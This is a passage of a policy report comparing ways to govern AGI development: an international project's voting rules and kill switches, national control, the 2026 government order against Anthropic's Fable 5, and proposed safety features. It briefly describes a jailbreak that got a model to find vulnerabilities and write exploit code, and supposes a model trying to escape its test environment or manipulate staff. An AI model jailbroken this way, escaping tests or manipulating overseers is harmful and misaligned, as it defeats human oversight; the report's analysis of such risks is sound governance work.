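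Members' voting shares were based on their expected use of the network. The United States started with 60.1%, and its share could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without its support. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members holding another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least some European votes were necessary. But if the Europeans withheld their support for 60 days on matters such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5%, which those three could supply. In practice, members settled most questions unanimously.

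MacAskill and Hadshar conclude from this that governments can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic value, and that the leading country may gain from sharing it even when it could act alone. The agreement took only two years to negotiate because few countries took part and they put off the hardest questions. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States would be less willing to share AGI, because it would matter far more to armed forces than satellites did, and that private companies own most of the chips.

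The comparison seems weakest on renegotiation. America's partners accepted poor terms in 1964 because everyone expected its lead to shrink, and the permanent agreements of 1973 did cap its vote at 40%. MacAskill's draft treaty is also an interim arrangement, to be replaced within five years of AGI's development or in 2045, whichever comes first. But AGI might widen the American lead, and a government with that much power would have little reason to give up votes. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if it expects its dominance to grow.

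### Members and outsiders

The plan has nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included because the chip industry depends on their companies. MacAskill leaves Taiwan, where TSMC is based, out of the founding group in the hope of attracting China. Taiwan could buy a stake later, and China would be invited to join without a founder's rights.

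Governments would fund the project and contract the work to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. MacAskill's summary describes a ban on all frontier training outside the project, but his draft treaty would let members train above 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approves and its inspectors verify that the model is not gaining the ability to automate AI research. In a companion note, summarised in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), he says he wants to restrict only the most dangerous abilities and encourage helpful ones such as forecasting, although he isn't sure that developers can separate them.

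This limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. At the speeds MIRI assumes, the chips OpenAI was using in December 2025 would reach it in about a week, while a cluster of 16 H100s would need about 2,000 years. Inspectors could ignore small clusters at first, and the limit would barely affect universities and most companies. Like MIRI's limit, it would have to fall as training methods improved.

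Countries that stay outside can be in "good standing" if they do not train above the limit without permission or attack members. In return they would get cheap access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products, a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the profits. Countries that refuse would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill aims to give outsiders something to lose, so that they have less reason to steal model weights or race.

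Their share of the profits would be small. The plan reserves 10% of the equity for all countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half by population. If every country qualified, India would hold about 0.9%. New Zealand, one of the eight smaller founders, would hold more than twice as much if those founders divided their stake evenly, though it would have to invest and India would not. MacAskill concedes that the arrangement underrepresents most of humanity but defends it as perhaps the best that the US government would accept.

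### How the votes add up

Suppose the project has 100 shares. The United States holds 52, the other eight founders hold 15 between them, countries in good standing hold 10, and later buyers can purchase the remaining 23 in stages. Each share held by a country carries one vote. A simple majority settles ordinary questions, so the United States decides them alone.

Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and what principles to train into it, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. If Washington wanted to release a model's weights, it would need at least 15 votes beyond its own 52. The other eight founders have exactly 15 between them. If one of them refused, and the eight held equal stakes, the total would drop to about 65 votes, and Washington would need support from other shareholders. Any four founders could block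 the release, however few shares they owned, because only five would be left in favour.

The United States can block any major decision, since everyone else together has only 48 votes. Countries outside the founding group, including China, could not block anything that all nine founders wanted. Even if they bought all 23 available shares, they would together have only 33 votes, just under a third.

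These sums change if companies invest, because their shares earn profits but carry no votes. The American fraction of the votes grows as the number of voting shares falls.

| Who buys the last 23 shares | Shares that vote | US share of votes | Further votes the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all 23 | 100 | 52.0% | 15 |
| Countries buy 12, companies 11 | 89 | 58.4% | 8 |
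| Companies buy all 23 | 77 | 67.5% | none |

Once companies own 22 shares, the United States has two thirds of the votes by itself. It would presumably have two thirds at the start as well, since nobody will have bought the last 23 shares yet. The 10 shares for countries in good standing may not carry votes either, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions only among the benefits of membership. If none of those 10 carried votes, the United States would reach two thirds once companies owned 12 shares.

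In MacAskill's main proposal this would not be decisive, because the United States would still need the support of five other founders. But the draft treaty in his appendix omits that rule and requires only two thirds of the votes. Under that text the United States alone could choose the company that builds AGI, deploy the model, declare another country out of good standing and amend the treaty. The omission may be a slip in what MacAskill calls work in progress. Intelsat's rule guarded better against one country deciding alone. Important decisions required a fixed 12.5% on top of the American vote, so the United States could never have passed one by itself, whatever its share.

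### Locks on the weights and the data centres

Half of the project's computers would be in the United States, its strongest member, and MacAskill worries that an American government might seize them once AGI existed. The members' votes would then matter little. He proposes two safeguards against a seizure.

The first is to encrypt the model weights and give each founder one part, so that nobody can read them unless six founders agree. One method he suggests is Shamir's secret sharing, in which the decryption key is the height of a curve at zero and each founder receives a different point on the curve. The curve is a polynomial of degree five, so any six points determine it, while five points leave every possible key equally likely.

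This protects the weights in storage, but chips need them in readable form to train or run a model. A government could wait until six founders had unlocked the weights for routine use and then occupy the building, unless engineers could build chips that hid the weights even from whoever controlled the hardware. MacAskill supports the idea only if it is technically feasible.

The second safeguard is a set of kill switches in the data centres, to which the leaders of all nine founders would have access. The plan doesn't specify whether one founder could use them alone. If one could, New Zealand could stop the project despite having little influence through its votes. If several had to act together, the United States would have time to disable the switches. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill admits that the United States might refuse the switches.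 He offers a weaker version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the United States seized the project, its partners could then destroy their chips, but it would keep its own.

### Against the alternatives

MacAskill thinks the realistic alternatives to an international project are a project run by the United States alone, private companies under regulation, and a project led by the United Nations. His case is strongest against the US-only project. A coalition would limit the power of any one government and look more legitimate abroad. It might also have a larger lead, because it would pool its members' resources. The drawbacks he lists are more bureaucracy, which might let a competitor catch up or lead to a fatal mistake with a misaligned system, and more places from which spies could steal the model weights.

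MacAskill expanded on the point about power in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026). He argued that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of turning authoritarian during the transition, but that five are unlikely to do so together. He added that if governments wrote an AI's principles jointly, each would want to stop it from helping a leader stage a coup. He accepted that there is "a huge tension" between his support for one dominant project and his wish to keep power widely distributed. But he answered that in a world with an international project, the alternative would probably have been a purely American one.

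The strength of that argument depends on the founders' rule. If an American president can pass major decisions alone, as the draft treaty could allow, it doesn't help much that the other eight governments remain democratic. With the rule, they could refuse to approve an AI loyal to him, provided he obeyed the treaty.

Compared with regulated private firms, a joint project would be more likely to have a monopoly, which would give it more time to deal with misalignment. Government involvement might also improve security. But MacAskill expects a joint project to bring less innovation and a greater danger that someone abuses the concentrated power, and this is the alternative he is least sure his plan improves on. The UN alternative would be more legitimate and more likely to include China. He considers it less feasible, because it would require larger concessions to authoritarian countries and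 could stall in the Security Council, where five countries have vetoes.

He tentatively judges an international project the most desirable of the feasible options, though he has since become more hesitant. He now gives more weight to the possibilities that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve alignment. Both would reduce the need for a monopoly. He has stopped working on the subject, and published the plan mainly so that a decent design exists if a shock suddenly makes governments want one.

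### Why the United States would join

The plan asks the leading country to accept limits it doesn't have now. MacAskill tries to keep those limits small by giving other countries a say over only a few decisions, while the United States runs the project day to day. In exchange, the United States would share the cost with other countries, get first claim on advanced chips and attract foreign researchers who might not want to help one country dominate. He also thinks many of the best American researchers would work more willingly, and accept stricter security, if their own government were not solely in charge.

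Sharing the cost is the least persuasive of these reasons at present. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. But American companies have raised enormous sums without governments. Anthropic's commitments to buy compute alone approach that figure, though the spending is spread over years rather than going to one run.

MacAskill adds that other countries could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, sell them to China, close their markets to American AI, or forbid their citizens to work on it. At the extreme, some might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war. He grants that this is far from how allies behave today, but argues that governments facing the total loss of their power would act differently.

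That creates a timing problem. MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely if American leaders believe that an intelligence explosion is close, but he thinks they probably won't. The allies' best threat, cutting off new chips, also gets weaker every year because it would not stop the chips already installed in the United States. MacAskill and Hadshar note that the allies would lose this leverage once America owned enough chips to develop AGI. So the allies would have to make serious threats before Washington saw any need for an agreement.

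The United States has recently shown some willingness to cooperate on the uses of AI. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative on using what they call "Super Intelligence" to speed up scientific discovery and widen researchers' access to computing. At least five of MacAskill's nine founders took part (the United States, Germany, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand). But sharing computers with scientists is a much smaller concession than letting Germany or Japan help decide when an American company may release a model, and President Trump had rejected international governance of AI only weeks earlier.

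### How the countries left out would react

China is the hardest country to persuade, because joining would mean giving up its own frontier development for a minority stake in a project that its main rival runs. MacAskill proposes offering China profits and promises about sovereignty, but nobody could force the coalition to honor that offer once it had superintelligence.

A coalition would also be harder to resist than the United States alone. *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a repost of another Forethought note on joint projects, argues that outsiders might threaten war or chip embargoes to gain access to a single country's AGI. Such threats are less likely to work against a group that has more military power and controls the whole chip supply chain. If the project in effect became a world government, as the note considers possible, excluded countries would have strong reason to act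 before that happened.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think an international monopoly would meet some of the same obstacles as the Baruch Plan, the failed 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy. They also warn that a country that fears being overtaken may start a preventive war. They think China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, but might start if it came to believe that the United States was. A coalition of America's allies that openly sought a decisive lead could well prompt China to start racing too.

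Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research has better prospects and might succeed even if larger schemes fail. No country wants a rival to lose control of its AI. For much the same reason, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But such research would leave each country free to build AGI, so it could not provide the breathing space that a monopoly is meant to give.

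### Larger training runs

MAGIC would train stronger systems only after its researchers had shown that weaker ones were safe. MacAskill wants his project to go faster at first, funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it was decisively ahead and could slow down later. Governments could help by guaranteeing large orders for chips, commissioning power stations and waiving environmental rules. He wants this to start fairly soon, because governments may find it politically hard to put $1 trillion or more into one project.

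He accepts that this would bring AGI forward, but thinks it is worthwhile if the developers gain the ability to stop and start development. He argues that the later months are worth more because AI systems could by then do much of the safety research. Even imperfectly aligned systems might be useful if they were only about as capable as people, since the developers could control them or pay them.

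If compute needs fall to a third each year, as MIRI assumes, a training run three times larger would put the project roughly one year ahead of a rival with equally good methods, and a run ten times larger roughly two years ahead. If the project then used its whole lead for pauses, AGI would arrive at about the same time as it would have anyway, but the project would have a year or two to study systems close to AGI with no competitor close behind.

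That gain disappears if a rival steals the weights or responds by building larger clusters of its own. It also depends on the project slowing down. MacAskill's draft requires a two-thirds vote to adopt a safety policy for training and to deploy a model, but it does not list a pause in training as a major decision. Unless the safety policy required a pause, the United States could decide alone to continue training.

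## The case for control by one national government

If the US government could outvote all its partners in an international AI project, it might prefer to run the project alone. People who want it in charge of AI propose very different arrangements. Some want the state to run a project that reaches AGI before China does. Others want the public to own the AI companies, or at least half of them. A more modest proposal would keep the companies private but let officials block a dangerous model, which is roughly what the government did to Anthropic in June 2026.

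### A project to reach AGI before China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and expected the US government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading developers and cloud companies to work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, without an outright seizure. Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

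The first argument for national control is that a government could better protect AGI from theft. If AGI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, foreign intelligence services will try very hard to steal the weights, and a successful theft would wipe out a lead that cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Hastings-Woodhouse cites research by the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, which found that companies may be unable to keep a determined state out without government help. A government can vet staff, guard buildings and send people to prison for leaks. Aschenbrenner also thought it absurd to let the head of a start-up command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, when the armed forces already have a chain of command that ends with an elected president, whom courts and a legislature can restrain.

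A single project would also end the race between American companies. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy at the time let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was overtaking it. A single project could draw up one list of dangerous abilities and stop whenever a model showed any of them.

China would remain a rival. The commission wanted a programme "dedicated to racing", and a project that Congress had funded for that purpose would be hard to stop halfway. Aschenbrenner answered that a large enough lead would leave some months for alignment work, but his argument has the same weaknesses as MacAskill's similar one. He also assumed that one Western project is safer than several, which other researchers dispute.

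The government might be able to take control without buying the companies. Under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, the president can require firms to accept contracts needed for national defence and can control the distribution of essential materials and services. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that an administration could use these powers to take up so much computing capacity that nobody else could train a frontier model. It would need to direct very few firms, since five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. But lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts, and by late 2026 the government had not tried it.

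### Public ownership

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, also wants the government to take over the AI companies, but on grounds of sovereignty (*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, 2026). People inside these companies openly discuss the chance that their products will kill everyone. Ackerman cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance above 10% within a decade. Outsiders cannot tell whether such forecasts are sincere or meant to raise share prices. Ackerman thinks the owners should lose control in both cases, because they are either building a weapon of mass destruction or deceiving the public about it.

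Ackerman would nationalise advanced AI without compensation, and he thinks the Defense Production Act could provide the means. That looks doubtful, because the Act is mainly a tool for placing orders, which the government pays for. The US Constitution also requires compensation when the state takes private property for public use, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Ackerman also dislikes how deeply AI is becoming embedded in the American security agencies, but nationalisation would give the models to the government that runs those agencies.

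On 18 June 2026, about three months before his bill to ban superintelligence, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, equal to half the equity of every company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, according to Aruba Today's *Bernie Sanders pushes 50-percent public stake in AI giants*. Large companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI work. A public fund would hold the shares, and a seven-member commission would vote them. The president would nominate the commissioners from a bipartisan list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

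*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Senator Bernie Sanders, puts the proposed fund's initial value at $7 trillion. An annual dividend of 5% would total $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American.

Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, argues that AI is built on a public resource. Developers trained their models on books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations that millions of people produced, mostly without asking or paying them. He compares it to oil, whose revenues Norway and Alaska put into public funds. The comparison supports sharing profits with the public better than it supports giving the public a say in decisions, since Alaskans receive dividends without running an oil company. Sanders bases his case for control on a simpler democratic argument, that a handful of billionaires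 should not decide everyone else's future.

Owning half of a company's shares might not give the government half the votes. Because of the founders' special share at Anthropic, half of that company's ordinary stock would carry only about 25% of the votes on most matters. To give the commission the veto that Sanders promises, the law would have to override that arrangement and Zuckerberg's voting majority at Meta. Ownership would also change the government's interests. The fund would pay more when AI companies grew faster, so a commission that slowed them down would reduce every voter's dividend.

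Fortune (2026) reported that the bill had no official cosponsors when Sanders introduced it. But the general idea also has supporters on the right. President Trump has proposed that the government take a stake in AI companies, though the White House has not explained how large the stake would be or how officials would use it. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would put the shares into savings accounts for children.

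### Power over private companies

A government can also leave AI companies in private ownership and claim only the power to block dangerous models. Private investors keep paying for the chips, engineers stay where they are, and officials need only recognise a dangerous model. A mistaken order is also easier to undo than a mistaken nationalisation. In early June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a government power to block a frontier model if outside assessors found that it posed unacceptable risks. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Within days the government issued such an order against Anthropic without those protections.

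### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security. Officials had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

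Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, then found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He said the jailbreak enabled a cyber weapon. An official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless and had not taken the request seriously. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything. According to the source, the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable down within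 90 minutes.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded the shutdown with a program that sent Fable a greeting every minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

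In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company said the flaws Fable had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. No developer can currently make a model completely immune to jailbreaks. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a frontier model.

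Later tests supported the company on the main technical point. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. The company also tested eight models on the single exploit, and all of them could write it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an interest in these results, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the tests. Officials, however, had told Fox Business that the jailbreak opened up the full hacking ability of Mythos. They may have feared that the same trick would work on more harmful requests, but the published evidence does not show that it did.

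On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. The company promised to give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside compute for government testing. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

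### Whether the order was legal

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately notify one company that a particular export now needs a licence. It had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had apparently never used export controls against a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

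Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet the order covered foreigners from every country, and Commerce did not specify which military-intelligence uses it meant. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

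It is harder to say whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under American rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or its code. The export-control office decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as an export, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

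Commerce could reply that access lets foreign developers copy much of a model's ability through distillation. According to Harvard Law Review, this probably would not persuade a court, because the rules on foreigners inside the country exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the original program from it.

Rozenshtein suggests another route, in which each of Fable's answers might count as controlled technology if those answers could help someone build hacking tools that the law already controls. He finds the legal framework plausible on its face, while Harvard Law Review calls it novel and uncertain. Both have to infer the government's reasoning. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover remote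 access. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, before the case could settle much.

### The earlier ban on Anthropic

Some observers suspected a grudge, because the administration had already tried to end government use of Anthropic's products. The company had refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. In March a federal judge in San Francisco suspended these measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second Pentagon designation under a different law while it considered the case.

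The government lost the larger dispute but kept part of the ban. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 10 June in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that agencies were pressing for the new tools but the White House had given them no guidance. Nextgov (2026) reported that later that month, amid the dispute, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos, though the agency has obvious uses for a model that finds software flaws.

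The export order came two days after that June report. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking skills. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. None of this proves retaliation. Amazon's report was real, and officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW. But that was a request, not an order that took effect immediately like the one Anthropic received.

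### What the order could and could not do

The government cut off worldwide access to a frontier model in one evening with a single letter, without a new law, a hearing or police involvement. It could act this quickly because the company kept the model's weights on controlled machines and chose to obey. The same letter would have done little to restrict an open-weight model such as Kimi.

The order was fast but imprecise. Officials wanted to keep foreigners away from two models, but they also cut off every American customer, including people who were using Mythos to protect computer systems. Greenberg Traurig warned companies to search their software for hidden connections to Fable, because a sales or coding tool might be sending it requests automatically. Rozenshtein worried that a ban on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers best able to fix the problem. Weaker models that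 could do everything in Amazon's report stayed online. The order also did not restrict training, so Anthropic's American employees could presumably have kept building a successor.

The process was weakest on accountability. The public learned of the decision from Anthropic and read the letter only because someone gave it to the press. Commerce published no standard that Fable had failed, and no independent assessor reviewed the evidence before the order took effect. Just Security suggests that officials may have had no better tool, because without broader AI safety rules they can only send private instructions to one company at a time. The episode is therefore a good argument for replacing a cabinet secretary's improvised orders with a blocking power that has published tests and a right of appeal.

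### The September accord

Three months later the administration tried a much gentler approach. On 29 September President Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee study the results. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the accord covers protection against AI systems that access other systems without permission.

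Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said a committee of about ten people would watch over it. It contains no penalties, though under its text the steps might later become law.

The accord's signatories also disagreed about the danger, so the public could hardly rely on it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, reported that Amodei had called that month for leading firms to slow down, while Huang and Zuckerberg had played down fears of runaway AI. Trump promised never to stifle the technology, but his administration had switched off a leading model in June, so companies could hardly rely on that promise.

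The accord has since become slightly stricter. In early December, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An auditor can tell a company's board that the company's controls are failing, but under the accord the company still decides what to do about it.

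### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed writing the government's power into law. Three serious bills were under consideration in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original version in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would have required audits, risk assessments and incident reports from the largest developers, and set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who cosponsored it, has since produced a revised version that leaves stronger state laws in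 place and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But companies would know beforehand that they had to ask, whereas under the June order Anthropic found out three days after launch.

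The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would involve the government most directly in the companies' work. It would station government evaluators inside them and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, giving officials some say over training, which the June order did not cover. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, a long time in a field where Anthropic had to respond to a jailbreak within three weeks.

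All three bills depend on a regulator that can judge frontier models, and the June dispute showed how hard that is even for specialists. The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the same jailbreak was a cyber weapon or routine defensive work. Anthropic has since proposed a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A regulator could adopt such a scale, but might not want one written by the companies it regulates.

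### Seven safety features for a national project

If the government ran the whole project, it would also have to restrain itself. After interviewing experts in AI safety and governance, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features intended to make a centralised US AGI project less dangerous, though she takes no position on whether the United States should centralise development. Each feature seems to require something specific of the government.

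| Feature | How it would work | What it requires of the government |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Staff report at regular intervals, after large increases in compute, and whenever a model shows a listed ability | Leaders act on warnings and do not punish the people who send them |
| Pauses | Any technical employee can halt a training run; longer halts need senior approval | Leaders tolerate delay in the middle of a race |
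| Board | Technical experts approve or reject each major step | Congress gives the board legal power, and the president respects it |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work; another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Officials can hire people who understand both AI and risk |
| Geopolitics division | Staff track rivals and plan for theft, military threats and internal power grabs | Officials plan honestly for misconduct by their own superiors |
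| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check a treaty that limits AI | Leaders want to keep the option of stopping |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI systems may do in research and adds oversight as work speeds up | Human overseers can keep up |

The pause procedure is detailed. An engineer who saw a model trying to escape its test environment would tell one designated person, who would stop the run. That person would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might have to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams within an hour, and a credible threat would be reported to the board and a senior official within several more hours. Only the board could decide whether to resume the run. The president could also order a halt, but would have to go through the same designated person, because the data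 centre would have no outside connection.

Even without an emergency, the project would stop at fixed points: before and after the main training run, before anyone used the model internally, and before the model got access to new systems. At each point the technical team would have to present a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that continuing is safe. The board would need a supermajority to let the project continue. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A government that adopted her rules to beat China would therefore be committing in advance to stop, perhaps for a long time, while China continued.

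Most of the other features depend on the board, and American precedents for it are not very encouraging. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the government's nuclear weapons sites, has qualified members but can only make recommendations. Hastings-Woodhouse considers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission the closest analogy because it can issue binding rules, but President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025. An AGI board would have to tell a president to halt the country's most important project, and its members would need to believe they could do so without losing their jobs.

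Finding those members would be difficult too. Specialists in nuclear safety broadly agree on what counts as expertise in their field, but specialists in AI do not. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had never heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. The government could recruit from its own AI testing centre and from independent safety groups, but these are small, and many of the best-qualified people would already be working on the project they were supposed to judge.

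Her plan mostly sets aside the danger that the project's leaders might use AGI to seize power, though it keeps the board out of strategic decisions and has the geopolitics division prepare for an internal power grab. Staff could object through a formal dissent channel, with a representative to keep their names secret and a panel to hear the case. Anthropic could do much more in June 2026. It published its objections the same evening and later named the models that matched Fable's results. A third party also took the government to court. In a secret project with no competitors, the dissent channel might be the only way to object.

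## The case for many competing developers

Three separate arguments support leaving AGI to many developers. The first is that if several developers stay in business, people outside any one project will know enough about the technology to notice when something goes wrong and to speak up. The second is that competition produces better technology and gets it to more people. The third is that AGI will depend on so many firms that nobody could control it from a single place. People who accept these arguments still disagree about regulation. Some want very little, while others want a few licensed developers under firm rules.

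### Innovation and access

Adam Thierer makes the argument from competition in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which he wrote for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, four days before the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic. He sees markets as a way to find out which designs and uses of AI will succeed. Nobody knows this beforehand, so many firms try different things and customers choose among the results. If the government owned or directed the developers, officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches to back. They would probably not have picked some of today's leading AI firms, which the public had not heard of a few years ago.

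One of Thierer's historical examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter brought in to help fix the board, concluded that it had come to serve the airlines it regulated and that only abolishing it would help passengers. Thierer expects AI firms under government control to compete for officials' favour and then use the rules to keep newcomers out. He also fears that officials would pressure firms over their models' output. The Trump administration has taken stakes in a dozen companies and used its special powers over U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. With similar powers over an AI company, officials could press it to change how its models answer political questions.

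Central control can succeed for a while, as it did when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and sent the first person into space. *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise* (Frey, 2025) argues that Soviet planners could manage standardised production, but had no benchmarks for judging factories when technology was changing, and the economy stagnated. AGI development looks more like a period of changing technology than standardised production, since researchers still disagree about which methods will produce AGI. Frey has the same worry about big technology companies, and he wants governments to protect competition instead of particular firms. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so his argument also counts against the present arrangement.

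These precedents are good evidence about prices, variety and the pace of improvement, but much weaker evidence about safety. When Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, it kept the Federal Aviation Administration, and a new airliner still needs that agency's certificate before it can carry passengers. Airlines became free to compete on fares and routes under strict safety licensing, which is closer to licensed competition than to what Thierer wants for AI.

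### Rivals as a check

Competing developers employ people who can recognise flaws or abuses in each other's systems, and they have a commercial reason to expose them. In the June 2026 dispute over Fable, for example, researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak. Anthropic could then challenge the government's account of the danger by pointing out that rival systems found the same vulnerabilities, a comparison that would have been impossible with only one frontier developer.

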